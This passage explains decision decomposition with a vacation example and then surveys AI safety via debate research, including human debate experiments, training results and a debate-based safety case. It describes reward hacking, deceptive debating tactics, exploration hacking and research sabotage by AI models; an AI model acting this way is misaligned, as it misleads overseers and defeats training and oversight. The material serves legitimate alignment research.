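Researchers who rate the climates of real destinations have had the same argument about sums and exceptions. The best-known rating is the Tourism Climate Index, which Mieczkowski designed in the 1980s. Scott, Rutty and colleagues (2016), in *An Inter-Comparison of the Holiday Climate Index (HCI)*, give its formula:

TCI = 2 × (4 × daytime comfort + all-day comfort + 2 × rain + 2 × sunshine + wind)

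The two comfort ratings combine temperature and humidity. Each rating has a maximum of 5, and a high rating for rain or wind means there is little of it. The weights inside the brackets add up to 10, so the highest possible score is 100. Comfort accounts for up to 50 points, rain and sunshine for up to 20 each, and wind for up to 10.

Scott and colleagues object that a place can score well despite weather that would keep everyone indoors. Indeed, with perfect comfort and sunshine but ratings of 0 for both rain and wind, the index is 2 × (20 + 5 + 0 + 10 + 0) = 70, which is in the category "very good". Kovács, Molnár and Megyeri-Korotaj (2025), in *Projected climate suitability for Hungarian tourism in the 21st century*, also criticise the additive structure for missing the overriding effect of heavy rain and strong wind.

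Scott and colleagues proposed a replacement, the Holiday Climate Index. Its version for city trips is:

HCI = 4 × comfort + 2 × cloud + 3 × rain + wind

Each rating now goes up to 10. Rain and wind together have 40% of the weight, the same as comfort, and Scott and colleagues say this prevents a high score when either is severe. But the formula is still a weighted sum, and the same test gives 40 + 20 + 0 + 0 = 60, which is "good". Kovács and colleagues note that the index also allows negative ratings for severe rain and wind, but a rating of −10 for wind would take off only another 10 points. A real storm would also lose points for cloud, so the index will usually rank it low, but heavier weights can't guarantee that the way a condition can.

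The new index seems to fit tourists' behaviour better in winter. In Stockholm, the old index rated 91% of January as unacceptable, while the new one rated only 5% that way. In Paris, the only one of the six cities with suitable visitor figures, hotels recorded more than a million overnight stays even in the cooler months, which the old index rated as unfavourable and the new one as acceptable. These figures help compare how the two indices rate cold weather, but they provide little evidence about whether rain and wind override the other factors.

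Other indices contain exceptions. The Climate Index for Tourism, designed for beach holidays, uses a grid instead of a sum. Pogačar, Kuk and colleagues print the whole grid in *Identifying the tourism sector's exposure to climate change* (2025). A day that feels warm scores 7, the maximum, if clouds cover no more than half the sky, and 5 if they cover more. With more than 3 mm of rain it scores 2, and with wind of at least 6 metres per second it scores 4. When several of these apply, the most limiting one sets the score, so a warm day with both rain and wind scores 2, however sunny it is.

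The Camping Climate Index combines an average with exceptions. *High-resolution regional climate projections and tourism impacts in the Macaronesian archipelagos* (Rodríguez-Rull, Expósito and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average of a comfort rating and a sunshine rating. However, the index is set to 3 out of 10 on any day with a minimum temperature below 8 °C, a maximum above 34 °C, more than 10 mm of rain, or wind above 23 km/h.

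Setting the score to exactly 3 when there is a gale would raise the score of a gloomy, uncomfortable day with an average of 2. Rodríguez-Rull and colleagues describe the 3 as a maximum in one place and as a fixed value in another. Only the maximum makes sense, so the rule should be "the average or 3, whichever is lower". Alice's exception needs the same care. If Alaska's climate had scored −5, a rule that sets the score to 0 whenever rain ruins the trip would have raised that score.

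The weights also depend on the kind of trip. The Holiday Climate Index for cities gives comfort a weight of 0.4 and cloud 0.2. The beach version gives comfort 0.2 and cloud 0.4, with the same weights for rain and wind as the city version. A traveller who uses a published index therefore also accepts its assumptions about what the vacation is for.

### How errors spread

Some of the facts that go into a rule will be wrong, and the rule determines how much this matters. Suppose each of Bali's four costs has a typical error of $100 and the errors are independent. Some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The typical error of the total is the square root of the sum of the squares:

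√(100² + 100² + 100² + 100²) = $200

If all four errors went in the same direction, the total would be off by $400. This could happen if Bob took every price from the same outdated website, or if a change in the exchange rate affected the hotel and the restaurant together.

An error of $200 is larger than the $125 gap between the two trips. Alaska's three costs have errors too, so the typical error in the gap is √7 × $100, or about $265. The traveller can't be at all sure which trip is cheaper. But $265 is only 7.6 cost points, or about 3 points in the weighted total, and Bali led by 28.5, so these errors barely affect the overall choice. The rain exception moves Bali's total by 36 points, so a mistake about the rain could change which trip the traveller chooses.

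Errors that go in the same direction distort a product more than a sum. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of two factors that are each 20% too high, which makes their product 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If two costs are each 20% too high, their sum is only 20% too high. A traveller who multiplies a nightly rate by a number of nights and an exchange rate should therefore worry more about shared errors than one who adds up bills.

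"All of" rules have a different weakness. Suppose a trip requires ten facts to be true, and each is 95% reliable. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To be 95% sure that all ten hold, the traveller would need each fact to be about 99.5% reliable. If errors tend to occur together, the chance is higher than 60%, reaching 95% when the facts are either all true or all false. In a sum, by contrast, shared errors do more damage than independent ones.

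With an "any of" rule, the judge can mistakenly reject a true fact and still reach the right answer, since another fact may be enough. But the rule also gives a dishonest debater more chances to mislead the judge. If Bob offers ten false reasons, any one of which would settle the matter, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each, there is a 40% chance that the judge accepts at least one.

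With a cut-off, the effect of an error depends on how close the fact is to the limit. In the Camping Climate Index, an otherwise perfect day falls from 10 to 3 when the rain increases from 10 mm to 10.1 mm. An error of 5 mm would make no difference to a day with 2 mm of rain, but an error of 0.1 mm could sharply lower the score of a day at the limit. Lowering the score gradually as rain approaches the limit can soften this effect. That suits a beach, which gets worse gradually, but not a flight, which the traveller either catches or misses.

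Some evidence of this comes from real weather data. Rodríguez-Rull and colleagues compared simulated and observed weather at 16 stations and counted the days per month on which each index passed a high threshold. The typical error was 8.1 days for the Camping Climate Index and 6.1 to 6.7 days for the three weighted sums. At the airport on La Palma, in the Canary Islands, the simulation produced 18 too many good camping days a month, while the weighted sums were off by about one or two days on average. This could have happened if the simulated wind was often just below 23 km/h when the real wind was just above it. The camping index also uses different ratings from the weighted sums, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut-offs.

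A traveller can look for such weak points by changing one fact at a time and working out the answer again. The measure ρ quantifies the same concern for a whole decomposition tree.

### Do people estimate better in pieces?

The arithmetic so far takes the errors in the pieces as given. Whether people do better by estimating pieces depends on how large those errors are compared with the error of a direct guess. MacGregor and Armstrong tested this with 280 people who answered advertisements in a university newspaper in Oregon. The experiment covered ten quantities, six in one session and four in another. In each session, some people estimated every quantity directly, while others estimated the components of half of them, and the researchers combined those estimates using their own formula. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse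 if the estimate was too low. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 10 means the estimate was off by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Quantity | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
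| Area of the US | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.71 | 6.92 |

The last six quantities run into the millions or billions, and splitting improved the estimates for five of them. It worsened the estimates for three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted that splitting would help with the large quantities, because people have little feeling for very large numbers and can avoid them by thinking about smaller parts.

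But their summary makes both effects look larger than they were. They report "approximately a 20-fold improvement" for the large quantities, but they calculated this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a typical improvement of about fourfold, with gains ranging from none to fiftyfold. Their 458% increase in error for the smaller quantities also comes from subtraction, and dividing gives a typical increase of about 50%. Only three of the five improvements were statistically significant on their own.

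The pattern also appeared when they reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one of them, splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 for six large and uncertain quantities, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five smaller and more familiar ones.

Splitting failed worst on the question about Argentine immigrants. One component was the population of the United States, which the researchers assumed people would know, but the typical guess was wrong by a factor of about two. People's estimates of the parts varied as much as their direct estimates of the answer, so the split had replaced one hard question with several. Splitting worked for the wheat harvest, where people agreed more closely about the parts than about the total. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend checking this in advance with a small group, and estimating the whole directly if people disagree less about it than about the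 parts.

These experiments all used multiplication, so they don't directly test a sum of travel costs, where independent errors are more likely to cancel. The participants also had to rely on memory. A traveller who already has a fair idea of what ten nights in Bali cost may gain little by guessing the flight, hotel and food separately, but looking up the fare removes most of the error from the largest item.

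Splitting a question made people less confident but not much better at judging their own accuracy. Those who estimated the answer directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 10.9% were. Those who split the question expected 32.6%, but 9.0% were.

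## Running the debate over the sub-claims

With a decomposition tree and a combining rule, a judge could check every leaf fact and work out the answer without any debaters. The vacation tree is small enough for that, but many trees aren't. Debate offers a shortcut called *recursion*, in which the debaters pick one sub-claim they disagree about and debate it as if it were the whole question. They then do the same with one of its sub-claims, and so on until they reach a leaf fact. The judge checks that fact, and whoever was right about it wins the whole debate.

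### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate recursion with the task of counting the primes up to a very large limit. A computer can quickly test whether a single number is prime, but there are far too many numbers to check one by one, and even the best known counting method becomes impractically slow as the number of digits in the limit grows.

Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, because two correct counts would add up to the correct total. Bob points to a wrong count, and Alice has to defend it by splitting that half in two and stating a count for each part. They repeat this until the range contains a single number.

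Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are really six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | What Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime and 16 isn't | 15 |

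The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime in a different part, but each split has to add up to the number she is defending, so one of the parts would still have to include it. If she had started with six, she could have given the true count at every step, and Bob would have had no false claim to pick. Her best strategy is therefore to tell the truth at the start.

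Each step of the debate halves the range, so 16 numbers take four steps and about a million take 20. The judge only has to add, subtract and check one number.

The same method works for a long process such as a physics simulation. Alice describes the state of the process halfway through and at the end, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues note that this version works only if the process involves no chance.

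### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues proved a general result about such debates for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. For any problem in this class, there is a fast judge for whom perfect play by both debaters gives the right answer, in a debate whose length is limited in the same way as the memory.

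A judge alone can answer only questions they can work out quickly. If Alice makes one statement, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. If Bob can reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another layer of "there is a statement such that, for every reply...". A known theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE can take this form, including counting primes and playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

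A debate of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues explain that a computer could search all possible debates using about as much memory as one transcript takes.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is false, and for a large range he could only know that by counting the primes himself. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE. For debaters with realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano conclude in *Debate update* that the judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power. If the judge trusts more than that, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument, whose error neither side can find.

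### A dispute over the price of Bali

Suppose the traveller still has a budget of $3,500. Alice says Bali would cost $4,100, which would rule it out, and Bob says it would cost $2,675.

| | Alice | Bob | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | $2,900 | $1,500 | $1,400 |
| Lodging | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| Food | $350 | $350 | $0 |
| Passport | $250 | $225 | $25 |
| Total | $4,100 | $2,675 | $1,425 |

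The totals are $1,425 apart. If all four items differed by less than a quarter of that, the totals would be closer, so at least one item must differ by $356 or more. In general, a gap of G between two sums of n items means that some item differs by at least G/n. Here that item is the flight. The judge finds a fare of $1,500 on the airline's booking page, so Bob wins.

The choice of item can decide who wins the debate. Suppose Alice is right that the passport costs $250. If she could send the debate to the passport, she would win that round and therefore the whole debate, even though correcting the fee would raise Bob's total only to $2,700. One remedy is to allow recursion only on items where the debaters' figures differ enough to affect the answer. Another is to let Bob concede the $25, correct his total and continue to dispute the flight. The rules Barnes and colleagues developed allow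 such concessions.

### Disputes about conditions

An opponent can challenge a conditional claim by disputing whether the condition holds or whether the rule is right. For example, Alice claimed that if rain rules out the beach, Bali's climate is worth nothing to this traveller.

Bob can deny that rain rules out the beach. The debate then turns to the weather records, and perhaps to the number of dry hours on a typical January day. Or he can accept that the beach is out and attack the rule with his earlier point about temples and warm evenings. Weather records can't settle that, so the judge has to ask the traveller. The debate follows only one line, so Bob should attack whichever part he thinks is weaker, which would be the rule if the records show rain all day.

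Sometimes only one part is open to serious dispute. Everyone would agree that a traveller who needs a passport can't fly to Bali without one, so an argument about the passport will be about its delivery date.

The combining rule also determines who should pick the claim to check. Suppose Bob says that the trip is possible because the passport, the visa and the dates are all in order. His argument fails if any one of these claims is false, so Alice should pick. But if he says that at least one of three airlines has a seat, Alice has to deny all three, and Bob should pick the airline to check. If Alice could pick, she would choose an airline with no seats and win even if the other two had some.

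| Rule behind the claim | What the opponent can dispute | Who picks |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Any item with a large enough gap, or the list of items | The opponent |
| All of | Any one of the facts | The opponent |
| Any of | All of the facts together | The debater who made the claim |
| If–then | Whether the condition holds, or whether the rule is right | The opponent |
| Cut-off | The amount, or where the limit should be | The opponent |

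The PSPACE proof has the same structure. "There is a statement" corresponds to "any of", where the debater making the claim chooses, and "for every reply" corresponds to "all of", where the opponent chooses.

### OpenAI's debates between people

In these examples, both debaters answer the question they are asked and mean the same thing by their words. Barnes and colleagues ran debates at OpenAI in 2019 with people in all the roles, and found that debaters often do neither.

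Barnes and colleagues had debaters who understood physics well argue about puzzles from *Thinking Physics* before judges who knew little physics. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse answer by whatever means worked. Barnes and colleagues had also tried questions about a text from which the judge saw only quotations, but they preferred physics because its concepts were unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. They expected people to face the same difficulty when judging an AI system more knowledgeable than themselves.

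They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage rather than a small edge that would take hundreds of debates to detect.

In the early debates, debaters freely exchanged statements of up to 350 characters, and judges hired through the website Mechanical Turk tended to rush. Barnes and colleagues then tried capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The results still weren't reliable, so they concentrated on the rules. They would run debates, look for a dishonest tactic that worked, write a rule against it and start again. In August 2020 they also used a post called *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* to ask outsiders to try to break the rules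 and to offer $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters.

They also screened the judges. According to Barnes and Christiano, a judge had to answer all five questions correctly on a critical reasoning test. Judges also had to miss at least one easy physics question, so that the puzzles would still be hard for them.

### Evasion and structured rounds

In the free debates, a dishonest debater could avoid difficult questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and both debaters often repeated their best points.

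Barnes and colleagues replaced the free exchange with structured rounds:

1. Both debaters state their case at the same time, as a few short claims.
2. Each objects to parts of the other's case.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own case. A conceded objection becomes part of the case.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or the rounds run out. The judge decides the final round, and its winner wins everything.

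Both sides move at the same time, so neither gains an advantage by speaking first or last. Both also have to present their own case, because honest debaters had done badly when they only attacked. To make the test harder, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue in step 4.

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. The judge could then accept anything both sides agreed on, and anyone caught lying would lose. In training, both models might lie, so the assumption could be false. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy as long as it usually beats every kind of dishonesty. But they worry that a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a model no credit for becoming slightly less dishonest, which could make honesty hard to learn.

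They were also unsure what a judge should infer from a concession. If a debater has a 10% chance of winning, raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success improves its odds, so an objection doesn't show that the debater believes it.

### True claims that mislead

Structured rounds left debaters another way to cheat. If Alice makes only true claims that don't support her conclusion, Bob has to pursue one of them and finds nothing wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano therefore add what they call *meta-debate*. Every round also includes the question of which overall answer is better, given the answers so far, and the debaters can pursue this question like any other claim. This amounts to a debate about the combining step.

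Earlier, Alice reduced the vacation question to flying time, paperwork and time zones, which all favour Alaska. Bob can concede all three and move the debate to the extra question, where he argues that none of them concerns the week itself. In the budget dispute, a debater could accept all four prices and argue that the list leaves out travel insurance.

Barnes and Christiano also switched from asking judges whether a claim was true to asking them which of two answers to a question was better. Some claims are hard to call true or false, such as "The king of France is bald" when France has no king.

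### Ambiguity and cross-examination

The most persistent problem was ambiguity. In the iceberg debate, for example, the dishonest debater kept changing what "displacement" meant. Recursion makes this easier because it separates a short claim from the context that would have made its meaning clear.

Barnes and colleagues proposed a rule called *cross-examination*. Each time a model makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the model. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to the debate since then and so can't adapt its answer to it.

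Suppose Bob repeats his ambiguous claim that a passport takes two weeks. Alice asks the saved copy, "From which day to which day?"

- If the copy answers that the two weeks start when the passport office receives the application, Alice disputes that the traveller can leave on time, because Bob has left out the postage.
- If it answers that they run from today until delivery, she disputes the two weeks themselves and points to the passport office's website.
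- If it gives different answers on different attempts, she shows the judge the contradiction.
- If it refuses to answer, she shows the judge that.

Each question and answer can be up to 200 characters long. Alice can ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show. Most of this happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

Barnes and colleagues give an example with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and eventually has to defend the claim that there are two "between 5 and 10". This is true only if the range includes 5. Under cross-examination, the debater says that it doesn't, so the claim is false. If the debater had said that it does, the honest opponent would have objected that the total of nine counted 5 twice.

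In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP includes problems whose proofs are far too long to write out in a debate. The debaters can refer to details of such a proof, and the saved copies keep their descriptions consistent.

It is awkward to test with people because they can't be copied. One substitute is to rewind the debate whenever an answer surprises the opponent. Another is to put the question to a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no stable solution when models play it, because a debater needs to be predictable to its own copies but not to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model.

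### Looping and recursion payments

If the two debaters take random turns choosing where the debate goes, a dishonest one can use each of its turns to return to the same question, so the debate never reaches anything the judge can check.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to deduct points for recursion. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If one would, that debater loses the points and chooses the next question. If both would, the system picks one of them at random. Bob should accept that loss to reach the airline's booking page, where he expects to win, but a debater who only wants to delay the result would have to lose points again and again.

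### Probabilities that depend on each other

Many leaf facts are uncertain, so debaters have to state probabilities. Rewarding whoever gave the probability closer to the outcome then encourages overconfidence. Suppose an honest estimate gives the passport a 98% chance of arriving in time. Alice says 98% and Bob says 99.99%. The passport arrives in 98 cases out of 100, and Bob's number looks better in each of those 98. A model that learns to win as often as possible would therefore learn to exaggerate.

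A *proper scoring rule* solves this by giving debaters the highest expected score when they state their real probabilities. One such rule scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. When the passport arrives, Bob gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, on Alice. When it doesn't, he loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. Over 100 such claims, he gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6, so Alice has the higher total score. This works only if the developers train the debaters to get the highest score rather than the most wins.

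Separate probabilities can still mislead when the answers depend on each other. Suppose Bob knows that Bali's rain falls mainly in either the morning or the afternoon, but not which. Alice argues that there will be no time for the beach because the mornings are wet and the afternoons are wet. Bob's honest probability for each claim is 50%. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the judge will calculate a 25% chance that both are true, even though Bob knows they can't both be.

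Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, answers to a debater's later questions should assume that debater's earlier answers are correct. Bob therefore gives a 50% chance of wet mornings and, if the mornings are wet, a 0% chance of wet afternoons. The chance that Alice is right about both is then 0.5 × 0 = 0.

### From verdicts to training

In training, the model that predicts human judgments provides most of the verdicts that reward the debaters. Irving and colleagues point out that this predictor can be less capable than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers can test it by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same debates. Barnes told Filan that they would also have to keep retraining it, because the debates change as the debaters improve.

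In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A weaker model, which they didn't train, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. They asked it for a verdict eight times and averaged the results to set the rewards. If six verdicts favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

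Their debates had a solution and one criticism, sometimes followed by a reply, and did not recurse into sub-claims, but debate still helped. When Alice trained without a critic, she learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and her accuracy rose and then fell. With Bob as the critic, her accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near its peak for much longer. The benefit depended on limiting Bob's criticisms to 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length.

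Rewarding debaters based on verdicts also raises a theoretical problem, because the proofs about debate assume that the debaters already know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn how the judge rules from the verdicts. In its model, yes-or-no questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer answers each question, a Responder argues against the answer, and the judge gives a verdict, but nobody tells the debaters the right answer.

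In one of their examples, a single question keeps coming up, and the Proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The judge always rules for the right answer if the argument is the good one, and otherwise rules however the Responder suggests. A Proposer that starts at random has a one in four chance of picking the wrong answer and the bad argument. If the Responder then agrees, the judge accepts the wrong answer, and the Proposer gains nothing by changing it.

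A common definition of the Responder's goal allows it to agree, even though agreeing seems like an obvious mistake. If the goal is to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case, every strategy is equally good, because the Proposer then always has the right answer and an irrefutable argument, and the Responder loses every round. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided, which they call *regret*. To minimise regret, the Responder has to object whenever an objection could succeed. The expected number of mistakes in the example is then at most 1.5, however long the training lasts.

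Even this isn't always enough. In another of their examples, opposed debaters who minimise regret can get half the answers wrong, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest trying cooperation in training. That may be difficult, because cooperation requires models whose goal is already to find the right answer, and debate training is meant to produce such models.

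### What it would take to trust the model

Suppose that training has gone well and the model wins its debates. *Safety cases* are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their imagined system does AI research inside a company, and the main worry is that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument has four main claims:

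1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays the game well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. The model's error rate stays low once the company starts using it.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

The first claim means that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. A model could make this claim false by deliberately avoiding certain strategies in training, so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*. One test would be to keep training Bob against a fixed copy of Alice. If Alice's rewards hardly fall, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and they call this a major gap.

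Even models that aren't deliberately hiding good strategies may fail to learn them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in a form of debate where one side proposes sub-claims and the other estimates their probabilities. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that carried no information, rather than learning the honest play that the theory predicts.

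Buhl and colleagues support the second claim by comparing debate with an ideal but infeasible procedure that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a judge to rule at the end of each line of argument. The developer would have to show both that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure and that the procedure's answers are usually true. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first point.

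The second part can fail if a true claim has no step-by-step argument to support it. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that worked on all of a model's training data. A judge couldn't check it without going through the data. Similarly, a model that had read thousands of hotel reviews might correctly predict that this traveller would dislike Bali, but be unable to support the prediction with leaf facts.

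It can also fail if the judges make mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones, such as a bias towards emotional arguments. But suppose the best learner would make d mistakes if every verdict were correct. Lechner and colleagues show that in some cases k wrong verdicts raise that number to the order of d × k. With d = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, that is about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. A learner that sees the answers directly, with 100 of them wrong, would make only about 140 by the same rough estimate. These are specially constructed worst cases, and real judges' mistakes may do much less harm, but the result shows that a low rate of wrong verdicts doesn't guarantee a low rate of wrong answers.

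The third claim relies on continuing to train the model while the company uses it. Debates keep evaluating its answers and actions, and the developers regularly retrain it on the results. In a summary for other researchers, UK AISI says that debate is supposed to make the reward correct, together with good human judgments and solutions to exploration hacking and obfuscated arguments. Continued training is then supposed to keep the model's behaviour in line with that reward, as long as no small number of mistakes could do much harm.

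The fourth claim is about that last condition. In the imagined setup, the system works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection. It then hands over a research paper, and the company resets everything. Before anyone uses it, a version of the model trained to check papers debates the paper several times, and the paper has to pass every time.

The developer then compares the expected number of errors with the number that sabotage would require. In a hypothetical session of 2,000 actions, a 0.1% error rate would produce about two bad actions. That is reassuring if successful sabotage would take 50, but not if it would take one. Buhl and colleagues assume that the bad actions would be as harmful as possible, because a sabotaging model would choose them carefully. The argument fails if a single action could be disastrous, since retraining the model afterwards would be too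 late. Even for their low-stakes setting, they don't think current techniques can support a strong version of the argument.

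## How many facts the judge must see

Recursion saves the judge work because a debater can make one claim about a large group of facts, such as the number of primes in a range, and then defend it. If debaters could only show the judge single facts, the judge might need to see many more of them. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyse this simpler game, which they call *feature debate*, and ask when the right answer wins and how long the debate has to be. In slides about the paper, they use the vacation question as an example of a problem that nobody can state formally.

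### The rules of feature debate

A feature is a basic fact about the world, such as the brightness of one pixel or whether the traveller has a passport, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The right answer is also a number from 0 to 1, given by a function f, a combining rule applied directly to these leaf facts. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes, 0 means no, and 0.7 means a 70% chance of yes.

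1. Both debaters see every feature of the world.
2. They name their answers at the same time.
3. A random draw decides who speaks first. The debaters then take turns revealing one new feature each, for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N features.
4. The judge forms an estimate. Each debater's score is the opponent's distance from the estimate minus their own distance from it.

The debaters always tell the truth about features. The judge can check any one feature, so a debater who lied about one would lose as soon as the opponent pointed out the lie.

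The judge's estimate, written f̂, is

f̂ = E[f | the features shown]

The judge averages the right answers across every world that fits the features shown, weighting each world by how likely it seemed beforehand. Suppose a trip requires two facts to be true, and the judge gives each an independent 50% chance. The judge's estimate starts at 25%, rises to 50% when Bob shows that one is true, and reaches 100% when he shows the other.

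This judge calculates perfectly, but its one mistake is to treat the facts the debaters choose to show as if they had come up by chance.

### Which answers do best

Suppose Bob argues for the higher answer and Alice for the lower one. Bob always reveals whatever will raise the final estimate most, and Alice whatever will lower it most. With best play, the estimate can end in two places, depending on who speaks last:

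Alice last: max min max min … max min f̂

Bob last: min max min max … min max f̂

Each "max" is a choice by Bob and each "min" is a choice by Alice. Speaking last is never a disadvantage, so the first number is never above the second. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers for both debaters are exactly those between these two numbers, inclusive.

Suppose the judge's estimate ends at 40% if Alice speaks last and 70% if Bob does, and the truth is 90%. If Bob answers 90% and Alice answers 60%, Bob scores 10 − 20 = −10 points when he speaks last and 20 − 50 = −30 when she does, so he loses 20 points on average. If he answers 70% instead, he scores +10 and −10, which average to zero. Bob loses points by answering truthfully because he can't convince the judge in the time available.

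A debate's error is the distance between the truth and the winning answer. In the worst case, it equals the distance from the truth to the farther end of the range, which here is 50 points.

### One fact too many

If the answer depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough. Either debater alone can reveal all of them, so both ends of the range equal the truth and any other answer loses points.

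If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as possible, even though the judge sees 2N features in total. The debater who is wrong can spend every turn on irrelevant features, which leaves the other debater one turn short of showing all N + 1 relevant ones. How much this increases the error depends on the combining rule.

Suppose a trip to Bali depends on an "all of" rule with ten facts, all of them true, and the debate has nine rounds. Bob shows the judge nine of the facts, while Alice raises only irrelevant ones. If the judge gave each fact a 50% chance beforehand, the final estimate is 50%, although the correct answer is 100%. If the judge gave each fact a 1% chance, the final estimate is 1%. The error approaches its maximum as the facts' prior probability falls, and Kovařík and Carey's proof uses facts whose prior probability is zero. A judge who gave each fact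 a 95% chance would start at 60% and end at 95%, an error of only five percentage points.

They call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other. If one of the ten facts had been false, Alice could have won by showing it on her first turn. With an "any of" rule, one true fact is instead enough to prove a "yes", and proving a "no" means going through the whole list.

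### A lamp with several switches

With some rules, the judge learns nothing about the answer until they see the last fact. For example, a hotel lamp might have several switches, each of which turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. If the lamp was off this morning and guests have since flipped an odd number of switches, it is on now. Logicians call this rule "exclusive or" (xor).

If each switch has an even chance of having been flipped, the estimate stays at 50% until the judge has seen every switch, because the last one could always reverse the answer. Unless one debater has enough turns to show them all, the judge's best answer is 50%, which is always wrong by 50 points because the lamp is either on or off. The debate therefore fails in every possible world, whereas in the "all of" example the large error occurs only when all ten facts are true, which may be rare.

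The estimate behaves differently if the judge thinks guests rarely touch the switches. Suppose there are three switches, and the judge gives each a 10% chance of having been flipped, but guests have flipped all three.

| Switches shown | Judge's estimate that the lamp is on |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| One | 82% |
| Two | 10% |
| Three | 100% |

After seeing each flipped switch, the judge assumes there are probably no more, but the next one reverses the judge's answer. The judge is confident after every switch, even after the second, when the answer is wrong. In a one-round debate, the estimate ends at 82% if the debater arguing for "on" speaks last. If that debater speaks first, the best move is to show no switch and leave the estimate at 24%, because showing one would let the opponent show another and lower the estimate to 10%.

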